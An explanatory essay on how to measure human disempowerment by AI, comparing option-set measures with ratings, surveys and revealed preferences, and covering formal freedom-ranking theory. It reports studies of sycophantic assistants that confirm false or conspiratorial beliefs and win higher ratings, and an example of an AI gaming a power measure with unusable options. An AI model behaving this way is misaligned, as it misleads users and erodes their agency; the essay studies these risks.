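# Measuring human disempowerment by AI: available options against reported satisfaction

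## What disempowerment, options and satisfaction mean

Human disempowerment by AI is the loss of people's ability to bring about outcomes they might want, where AI systems cause the loss or speed it up. It can happen to one user who can no longer do a task without an assistant, or to a whole electorate whose votes no longer change much. Some AI safety researchers want to track it numerically, roughly as economists track unemployment. They look for ways to measure people's options rather than asking people how well AI serves them, because people can be content with a system while it narrows what they are able to do.

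Suppose two freelance translators, Ines and Tomas, let the same AI assistant keep their accounts, and both give it five stars. Both used to do their own books, and Ines still could. She exports her records every month in a format that rival services accept, and she has told the assistant to save old versions so she can undo its mistakes. Tomas has forgotten how to do bookkeeping. His cheaper plan has no export feature, and he let the assistant overwrite his original records.

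Ines's and Tomas's ratings both honestly reflect that the service is pleasant and has done the job so far. The difference between them shows only when something goes wrong. If the company doubles its price or the assistant garbles a year of invoices, Ines has several options while Tomas has hardly any.

A person's option set consists of the alternatives they could actually take at a given moment. An export button that produces a file no other program can open adds nothing to it. The definition of disempowerment includes options a person might want, so it covers Tomas, who has lost the ability to leave his provider even though he may never wish to.

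Comparing two people's power is easy in a case like this one but hard in general. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) treats power as the set of futures a person can induce. One position is at least as powerful as another if its set contains the other's, or equivalently, if it does at least as well for every goal anyone could have. Ines can do everything Tomas can and more, so she has more power whatever either of them wants. Oberman's harder example is a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. Neither set contains the other, so ranking them requires a further judgement about which futures count for more.

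Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates power over other people from the power to do things. Bales calls losing the power to build a decent life "incapacitation", and humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation "disenfranchisement". Power over someone disempowers them only when it is illegitimate, and Bales calls this "domination". Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who sets the training and assigns the positions. The coach has plenty of power over the players, but they have agreed to it and get better at basketball. So an AI system directing what someone does is not by itself evidence of a loss.

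Evidence about any of this can come from the system, from what people do or from whether they approve. A structural measure uses what a system permits, whatever people do or say. For the accounting assistant, it might record whether a plan allows export and how long old versions remain available. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) takes this approach, starting from the possible states of the world, the actions open to people, the likely consequences and the goals people might conceivably pursue. A behavioural measure uses what people do, such as how often Ines corrects the assistant's figures. A satisfaction measure uses ratings, survey answers or observed choices as evidence that a person is well served.

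The same observation can be treated as behaviour or as a measure of satisfaction. If Tomas renews his subscription, the renewal is behaviour. An analyst who reads it as proof that Tomas likes the service is using it to measure satisfaction, and it is a poor measure because he has no other service to switch to.

### Losing the option, the skill or the wish

A person can stop doing something because it is no longer available, because they no longer know how, or because they no longer want to, and a usage log looks the same in all three cases.

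The missing export button is clearly a lost option, because no amount of skill on Tomas's part would bring it back. Oberman gives an example of lost skill. A driver relies on an assistant for directions and, finding them nearly always correct, stops checking them. After a year, the driver can no longer work out the route unaided. The roads are still there and the driver wants to go to the same places. Strictly speaking, the option set has shrunk, because the driver can't actually take the unaided route, but a structural measure based only on the map would not show this.

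Losing the wish to do something is different from losing the option to do it. Oberman describes the contrast as "goals intact and hands tied" against "hands free and aim moved", and adds that people feel neither change as a loss. Philosophers and economists call a preference adaptive when it has shrunk or shifted to fit the options a person has left. Adaptive preferences are hard to identify because people also change their minds for good reasons. For example, someone who stops wanting to do their own accounts may have found a better use for their time.

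How much lost skill matters is disputed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines disempowerment by what happens to people rather than by their capacities. An AI assistant disempowers a user to the extent that it leaves them holding false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not really theirs, or acting in ways that do not fit their values. By this definition, someone who could write their own letter about a local forest but sends an AI draft that misstates their view is disempowered, while a sailor who gains GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars is not.

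The sailor example is a fair challenge to a definition based on ability. Most of the outcomes the sailor might want are as attainable as before, and many are more so. The sailor has lost the ability to get home when the GPS fails, and whether that is a large loss depends on how often it fails and what else is on board. Sharma and colleagues also had a practical reason for their choice. Privacy restrictions limited them to single chat transcripts, which contain very little about what the user could do without the assistant.

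### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Much of the demand for measuring disempowerment comes from this paper.

Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Less visibly, these systems also need people to run. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs workers and customers, so both have reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, states and firms have less reason to do so, and votes and strikes carry less leverage. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states funded by oil revenue, where the government does not depend on citizens' taxes and so has less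 reason to listen to citizens.

The systems also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying, and if the state redistributes those profits, everyone comes to depend on it for income. By the end, people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Every step can result from ordinary competition, with each firm and ministry doing what works best for itself.

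The measurement problem arises at an intermediate stage that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People keep their wealth and may get richer, crime falls, and public services improve, but the share of decisions that people make, or could change, keeps shrinking. Output figures and opinion polls might look excellent throughout. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this to the present situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which produce more elaborate art and reach a wider audience than before while remaining marginal within the states around them.

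*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also considers the possibility that humanity is numerous and prosperous but has no influence, and adds that this disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. Anyone measuring disempowerment therefore needs to estimate both how much influence people have now and how much they could recover.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers the scenario unlikely as described. All its feedback reinforces disempowerment, Jedlička argues, and society drifts to disaster without serious opposition, whereas past technologies have met organised resistance and open conflict. This seems right as a criticism of the forecast. It is a weaker reply to the worry about measurement, which is that prosperity could hide the loss, because people resist what they notice. If Jedlička is right that resistance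 can change the trend, a working measure would help trigger that resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to detect and quantify disempowerment, and they sketch indicators for the economy, culture and politics. They acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against, and they leave open how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces them. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found no agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI and no empirical method for detecting society-wide effects. It called those effects highly speculative.

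### When the AI does what people intend

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system can disempower its users even when it faithfully does what they intend, because its recommendations change what they go on to want. They also argue that simple, predictable people are easier to please than people with many goals, which matters if the system aims at approval.

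People also would not necessarily notice. Mitelut and colleagues use neuroscience to distinguish feeling in control from being in control. In one leading theory, the brain predicts the result of an action, and a person feels in control when the prediction matches what happens, regardless of where the goal came from.

They define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being, and write it as a sum over the goals g₁ to gₖ that a person has at a given time:

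F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

Here f scores each goal by what it would contribute to long-term well-being and by the person's capacity to achieve it. In a plain sum of these scores, a big gain on one goal could offset the complete loss of another, so Mitelut and colleagues add a weight that penalises any goal whose score falls.

Mitelut and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which a person chose 10,000 times among four actions with the same average reward. When the value of each action only drifted at random, the person kept choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI with access to the person's values, which recommended the action that looked best and raised its value slightly, by 1/200 the size of the random drift. Over time the person settled on a single action. Giving the AI a fixed copy of the person's original values reduced this narrowing but didn't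 prevent it, while a hard limit on how far the AI could move any value kept the choices spread out.

The simulation assumes that advice feeds back into the person's values, so it can't show how often this happens to real users. It does show that narrowing can happen even with an honest, obliging adviser. All four actions stay available to the simulated person throughout, although Mitelut and colleagues describe the result as a loss of options. The person stops wanting to take three of the actions, but a structural measure that only listed the available ones would still count four at every step.

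### Why counting AI use is not enough

AI use is the easiest thing to count. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* (January 2026), David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, objects that many proposals do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost something important, or they may just be getting much more done. Krueger suggests adding other evidence to the counts, such as interviews with the people concerned.

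Formal measures of power have a similar problem. Krueger imagines an AI that gives someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. By a simple count of available actions, this person is the most powerful who has ever lived, yet they can do very little on purpose. Krueger's immediate warning is against giving an AI such a measure as its goal, since the AI might raise the count by handing out remote controls that people can't use. The example also matters for measurement because this person, like the driver, has an option but doesn't know how to use it.

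Krueger's other suggestions are more concrete. People may be more disempowered if they can no longer predict what a system will do, or if they approve its decisions without really checking them. A tester can look for careless approval by including cases that a reviewer ought to flag. Krueger also lists people's own reports of feeling disempowered. Such reports deserve attention, but their absence proves little, as Tomas's five-star rating shows.

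### Two tests for any measure

These arguments imply that any proposed measure should detect losses that people do not report, and should not indicate a loss when AI use helps them.

A measure can easily pass either test alone. One that always reports disempowerment will catch every hidden loss, and a satisfaction rating will seldom flag a helpful tool as harmful. Satisfaction measures have the most trouble with unreported losses, and some evidence suggests they can even be misleading, since Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for the Claude conversations with more potential to disempower. Counts of AI use have the opposite problem, because they rise even when the tool is helping people.

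*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a case in which AI helped students learn. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed some of them to use AI. Everyone then took a test without it. Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. The students who had used AI to explain things kept their gains. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays but had no such advantage a week later, although this group was very small and its members had chosen to use AI that way.

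*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this experiment with one by Shen and Tamkin that found the opposite result. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz. A count of AI use would have risen in both experiments. The researchers could tell the gain from the loss because they tested what people could do without AI.

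## What ratings, surveys and observed choices record

Testing what people can do without AI, as Contractor and Reyes did, is slow and expensive. Satisfaction is much cheaper to measure. An analyst can collect ratings users give on the spot, survey them later, or observe their choices and treat those as preferences. All of these can be good evidence of how well a service treats people, but each depends on assumptions that sometimes fail.

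### Immediate ratings

An immediate rating is a judgement a user gives during or just after using a system. Many chat assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the usual score is the positivity rate, the number of thumbs up divided by the total number of ratings. Experimenters more often ask for a numerical rating, for example from 1 to 7, of things such as how good a response was.

An analyst who takes a high rating to mean that the AI served the user well has to assume that the user could tell when rating it. Users often can. They know at once if an assistant answers in the wrong language or writes code that crashes, and ratings are a quick way to find such failures. Users are less able to judge tax advice, because errors may not show up until an audit. The analyst also has to assume that users who leave ratings resemble those who don't.

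Ratings also matter because developers train AI assistants on judgements of this kind. They build a preference model, a second AI model that predicts which responses people would prefer, and reward the assistant for responses it scores highly. If people approve of something that harms them, training can produce more of it.

### How users rate disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether ratings detect disempowerment. They first measured how often conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant could disempower people, using 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of distortion.

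The three types of disempowerment potential follow the researchers' definition of disempowerment and concern users' beliefs, value judgements and actions. In a mild case of reality distortion potential, the assistant fails to correct a wrong statistic. In a severe case, it confirms a user's belief in a government plot. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user hands over moral judgements to the assistant, for example by repeatedly asking who is right in an argument with a partner. Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write in a breakup message.

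The researchers graded the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values. They compared this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, but whether this disempowers the patient depends on how the doctor behaves.

Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three severe types, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with a hundred million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use.

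Sycophancy, in which the assistant agreed too readily with what users already believed, was more common than invented falsehoods, which were rare. Users typically asked for this confirmation and built on it.

Some transcripts also contained signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to return and tell Claude.

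The researchers studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion were rated positively more often than conversations overall. The same was true where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Where users had apparently acted, or made value judgements, against their own values, positive ratings were well below the overall rate.

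The low ratings offer limited reassurance because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret something are unlikely to click thumbs up. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. Some of the users who came to believe in conspiracies cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

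This evidence has several gaps, most of which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so it may have little to do with the response that carried the risk. Single conversations reveal little about what users did next. The classifiers also make mistakes. More than 95 percent of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is not a demanding standard on a four-level scale.

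The mix of people who give ratings can also change. Disempowerment potential rose over the period in the rated sample, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers could not establish why. Better models may have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

High ratings do not necessarily make training worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to select the best. Choosing from more answers had little effect on how often the selected answer was disempowering. Selection by the preference model therefore favoured these answers less than the raw ratings would suggest, but did not reliably screen them out.

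Even a perfect version of this study would cover only part of disempowerment, because it measures outcomes, not capacities. The researchers also did not study cases where AI narrows the range of actions people can take, which they leave to future work.

### Experiments with agreeable assistants

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, because researchers can randomly assign people to different assistants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third.

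In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either agreed with the forum or took their side. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

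In the remaining experiment, participants described a conflict from their past and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participants' actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable replies compared with the disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales.

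| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, people rated the agreeable replies higher and became less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received an agreeable one. Participants often called the agreeable assistant objective or fair. Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated a reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced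 their judgement just as much.

Whether the live chats did harm is less clear. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody else judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral assistant, so part of the difference may come from the disapproval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral assistant. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. These outcomes differ slightly from the ones Cheng and colleagues measured, but the results suggest that agreement alone may do less damage than the table implies.

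People may also rate an assistant lower for disagreeing with them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a model's default version with an "objective" version told to put accuracy first and two sycophantic versions. In a test where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9 percent of the time, the default 59.6 percent, and the most sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

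Yet when 200 people discussed policy questions with these assistants, they rated their satisfaction with the objective version at an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default, which already agreed with users a good deal. In a second study, 198 people revised their own emails using the assistants' feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between assistants. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions affected tone as well as agreement. People may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

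*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human preference judgements, in which the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so these results do not show that ratings generally reward flattery. Ratings are probably least reliable when users badly want a particular answer and cannot quickly check it.

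### Survey answers

In a survey, people look back over a longer period, and researchers usually average the answers or track how they change. Surveys can cover things outside the conversation, such as friendships, and can include people who no longer rate a service because they have stopped using it. Researchers can also ask people directly whether they feel less in control than they used to.

Researchers who treat the answers as a measure of welfare have to assume that people remember the period reasonably well, answer honestly and use the scale in the same way each time. The last assumption is the hardest to check. If someone gives their social life 6 out of 7, the score depends on their friends and on what they expect of friends.

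In their main trial, for example, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI at all. Those with an assistant were to have 12 conversations over three weeks on topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits. The researchers chose situations in which someone was considering something unwise or had already done it, so that uncritical agreement might do harm.

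After each conversation, people with the sycophantic assistant gave higher ratings than people with the other assistants, reporting that they felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. But the same people reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions over the three weeks, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group.

The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure. They detected no difference in how much time participants spent with others or how well participants felt others understood them. The groups differed more in how they compared the AI with other people. The neutral group felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this smaller gap accounts for 41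 percent of the effect on social satisfaction. If so, participants in the sycophantic group may have had much the same friendships as before but judged them by a higher standard.

A researcher who had asked only about satisfaction could not have told this apart from friendships getting worse. Satisfaction can also hold steady while people's situation gets worse, if they come to expect less. This is one reason some welfare economists also ask people what they are able to do.

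### Choices read as preferences

Economists often prefer to look at what people choose rather than what they say, because saying something has few consequences for the speaker. If someone picks x when they could have had y, economists infer that the person considers x at least as good as y, which they call revealed preference. To conclude that x is also better for that person, an analyst has to assume that the person knew about y, understood both options, did not simply take whatever came first on the screen, and wanted what was good for them.

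Observed choices cover people who never rate anything or answer surveys, and they can reflect reasons that no researcher thought to ask about. People also usually have to give up something, such as money or time, to make a choice, so they have more reason to take it seriously than a rating button at the end of a chat.

But the inference depends on which options are available. If x is the only option, picking it is compatible with every possible ranking. Tomas's renewal is slightly more informative, but it shows only that he prefers keeping the service to losing his accounts.

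Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment that largely avoids this problem. Each of 500 people had short conversations with the three kinds of assistant, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

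All three options were equally easy to choose, and an assistant gained no advantage from being tried first, so the choice is good evidence of whom people wanted to talk to next. It is weaker evidence of what would serve them over a longer period, because people could not learn from three rounds of chat with each assistant how weeks of use might affect them. Similarly, what people click on in a recommender system can differ from what they say they want to see.

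### The adaptive preference argument

Suppose that the survey is careful and the choice well informed. People might still be content because they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster examined this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used the idea to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction. Their argument can be set out in three premises:

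1. What people want, and what they will settle for, tends to adjust to what they think they can get.
2. People's satisfaction depends on how their situation compares with what they want and will settle for.
3. Losing an option can leave someone worse off even if they no longer want it.

The first two claims imply that someone can lose options and, after adjusting, be as satisfied as before. If the third is also true, a person whose satisfaction stays steady may still have lost something important.

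Sen's best-known evidence for the first premise is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, against 2.5 percent of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen argues that the widows had come to expect less. They may also have been more reluctant to complain to an official, which would make their answers less accurate but would not mean that their standards had fallen.

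Elster counts a preference as adaptive only if it changes without the person deciding to change it. A Stoic who trains to want less is not adapting in this sense, and neither is someone who tries both town and country life and learns that they prefer the country. Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by whether the preference reverses when the circumstances do. Someone who has learned that they prefer the country will still prefer it after moving back to town, while someone who had only adapted to the country will come to prefer the town.

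The second premise is easier to accept. The three-week trial gives it some support, although the change there appeared to be a rise in standards. But people do not always adjust fully, and they go on resenting many things they cannot change, so satisfaction measures will detect some losses.

The third premise is the most disputed. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes village women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently saw nothing wrong with their situation until a government programme informed them about it, and then they began to demand better. Few people would say the women had been well off until the programme arrived.

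The premise is less obviously true for someone who has gladly given up doing their own accounts. Anyone who believes that welfare is just getting what one wants will reject the premise, unless they also count what the person may want later.

The evidence from AI does not settle whether people stop wanting options they have lost. The participants in the sycophancy experiments had not lost an option and adjusted to its absence. Sharma and colleagues found contented users who had acquired false beliefs, which is a different problem from wanting less. To test for adaptation, a researcher could remove an option from some users, wait, and find out whether they want it, both before and after restoring it.

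### The charge of paternalism

If people's reported satisfaction is not enough to measure disempowerment, someone else has to judge what they have lost. Critics consider this paternalistic. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. An outsider can see that Tomas has no export button, but may not know whether he always hated bookkeeping, whether he is about to retire, or what else he needed the money for.

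Outsiders also tend to mistake unfamiliar lives for deprived ones. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that talk of adaptive preferences makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good, because a sceptic can attribute any such statement to adaptation.

Uma Narayan, also a philosopher, discusses women in a religious community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and veil in public. Many of the women see clearly what they give up and dislike some of it, but accept the practice as part of the best arrangement available to them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks their judgement must be defective. It is also a reason to measure options, because the women's choices make sense only in light of their alternatives.

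The same objection applies to the method used by Sharma and colleagues. An AI model reads a transcript and decides whether the user is handing over judgements or actions that depend on their values. The researchers accept that deferring to someone is not bad in itself, and that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". For example, a person who dreads writing difficult messages may be happy to let an assistant write them.

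Paternalism is a more serious objection to overriding people's choices than to measuring their options. Researchers can record that Tomas cannot export his accounts without making him switch provider or judging whether he should want to. The objection applies again when someone has to decide which missing options are important enough to worry about, a decision that is hard to make without considering people's own views.

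Analysts can make those views more informative by telling people what they have lost and asking again. If Tomas learns that he cannot take his records with him and still prefers the cheaper plan, an analyst has little basis for calling his choice a mistake. If the news alarms him, he gave five stars partly because he did not know. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may similarly like sycophancy less once they can see it, but their experiments did not test this.

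But information can only correct ignorance. If Tomas has adapted to having nowhere else to go, the news may not bother him. Researchers would then learn more by following Elster's approach and giving him a working export button for a few months to see whether he starts to care about keeping it.

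## Counting the options a person has

The simplest structural measure is the number of options a person has. An analyst lists what the person could do and compares the total with someone else's or with last year's. Giving Tomas a working export button would add one to his total. The main attraction of this measure is that it does not depend on how content the person is. It is also crude, and welfare economists have spent decades trying to improve on it, starting from a proof that three plausible assumptions leave counting as the only possible measure.

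### The Pattanaik–Xu theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set out three axioms, or conditions that a ranking of option sets by freedom should satisfy:

1. **Indifference between no-choice situations.** Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. **Strict monotonicity.** A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
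3. **Independence.** Take two sets, A and B, and an option x that is in neither. A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if A with x added offers at least as much as B with x added.

The ranking must also be transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The only ranking that meets all these conditions is the one in which a set with more options always offers more freedom and sets of the same size tie.

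Four options, a, b, c and d, are enough to sketch the proof. By the first axiom, {a} ties with {c}. Adding b to both keeps the tie, so {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ties with {c, d}, although the two pairs share no options. The same steps work for sets of three, four and so on. By the second axiom, {a, b} beats {a}. Adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} beats {a, c}, so three options beat two, and repeating the step shows that a larger set always beats a smaller one.

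Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem. If plausible axioms lead to a rule this simple, at least one of the axioms must be wrong.

They attributed the problem to the independence axiom. The first axiom implies that someone who can travel only by train has as much freedom as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If both can now also travel in a red car, independence implies that they still have equal freedom, even though the first person can choose between a train and a car while the second can choose only the colour of the car.

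Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the axioms one at a time and traces the counting to the first axiom rather than to independence. Independence requires that two sets keep their order when a shared option is added to both or removed from both. Foster finds the removal half much harder to defend, but dropping it only lets in rules that count up to some limit, say five options, and ignore the rest. The first axiom forces the counting because it treats all one-option sets as equal, however good or bad the option is. That makes sense for an analyst who knows only that the options differ, but analysts usually know more.

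### Near-duplicates and worthless options

The red and blue cars are one example of a general problem with counting near-duplicates. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) compares ten ways of walking to work with one way of walking and one of cycling. A plain count favours the ten walks by five to one, so an AI assistant could raise its users' scores by offering everything in several colours. The count also depends on how finely someone divides up the walks, and it can't compare infinite option sets.

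Worthless options cause a different problem, as with Krueger's remote control to the universe. The economist Amartya Sen objected that nobody can judge how much freedom a set of options offers without considering what the options are worth. In an example that Foster adapts from Sen, counting gives the same score to a set of three options that everyone considers great, terrific and wonderful as to a set of three that everyone considers bad, awful and dismal.

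Martin van Hees and Marcel Wissenburg reply in *Freedom and Opportunity* (1999) that such examples conflate how much freedom a person has with how valuable that freedom is. They think measures that weight options by quality differ in their moral standards, not in their ideas of what freedom is. This may be right about freedom, but disempowerment concerns outcomes that people might want, so a measure of it has to leave out options that nobody could want.

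Most people seem to judge freedom of choice by the number of options. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) showed 4,902 people in ten countries 15 pairs of health insurance plans, each covering one to three hospitals with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. For each pair, participants said which plan offered more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan was better overall. The researchers matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 ranking rules. The closest rule was based mainly on the number of hospitals for 68 percent of people when they judged freedom, but for only 16 percent when they judged which plan was better.

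Respondents were almost as likely to say the larger plan offered more freedom when the extra hospital was nearly identical to the two already covered (73 percent) as when it was clearly different (75 percent). When the extra hospital had ratings of 20 and 30 percent, 55 percent still said the larger plan offered more freedom, but only 25 percent thought it was the better plan, and 28 percent thought it was worse.

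The number of options still affected participants' overall judgement. When participants thought one plan offered more freedom but no better top hospital, they called it the better plan 48 percent of the time. The question about which plan was better overall always came last, after the one about freedom, which may have encouraged this answer. Participants were also judging plans for two imaginary patients, and nobody had to read through a long list. The study is good evidence of how people use the word "freedom", but it does not show that counting options measures what they would mind losing.

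### Counting only dissimilar options

In a later paper (2000), Pattanaik and Xu proposed a way to handle near-duplicates. An analyst decides which options are similar to each other, then sorts them into as few groups as possible so that all the options in a group are similar to each other. The analyst then counts the groups instead of the options, so the red and blue cars count as one option.

Counting options ignores degrees of similarity. As van Hees points out, a choice between a blue train and a red bus scores the same as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine. Van Hees also shows that measuring how different the options are, which seems a natural alternative, soon leads to contradictions.

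Van Hees replaces independence with a condition that takes account of how far a new option is from a set. For holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, a new holiday's distance from a set could be the difference in length between it and the nearest holiday already in the set. If two sets rank equally, adding the same option to both makes the set it is further from rank higher. If one set already ranks higher, it stays higher as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set.

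The one-week and four-week holidays tie, since each is a single option. The three-week holiday is further from the one-week holiday than from the four-week one, so when it is added to both, {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest holiday in either set, so adding it leaves {1, 2, 3} above {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week holiday is added first, {2, 4} ranks above {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then puts {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}, which reverses the earlier ranking. Measuring to the furthest holiday instead of the nearest does not solve the problem.

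Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, measures a set of options by the range it covers. Van Hees objects that, by this measure, people who may voice only far-left and far-right opinions have as much free speech as people who may also voice everything in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts that conclusion, but it is hard to believe. Grouping similar options is crude, but it at least gives consistent answers. Channel-capacity empowerment, a measure from research on artificial agents, avoids counting duplicates by treating actions as different only if they lead to distinguishable futures.

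### Counting options that someone would choose

Worthless options need a different repair. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu suggested starting from a list of preferences that a reasonable person might have, and ignoring options that come top on none of them. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, give one version of the rule. A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if

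#(max(A) − A_B) ≥ #(max(B) − B_A)

Here # means "the number of", and max(A) contains every option in A that some reasonable person would choose from A. A_B contains the options in A that no reasonable person would choose if B also offered them. So an option counts for A only if a reasonable person would choose it from A and would also choose it over everything in B.

Puppe and Xu's own rule is simpler. It pools the two sets, finds the options that some reasonable person would choose from the pool, and counts how many of them each set contains. But its rankings can form a cycle. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a certain central flat to each of three suburban ones, but they disagree about how it compares with two flats by the sea. The rule then ranks the three suburban flats above the two by the sea (3 to 2), the two by the sea above the central flat (2 to 1), and the central flat above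 the suburban ones (1 to 0). No numerical score can reproduce that ranking, so the rule is not much use for tracking disempowerment over time.

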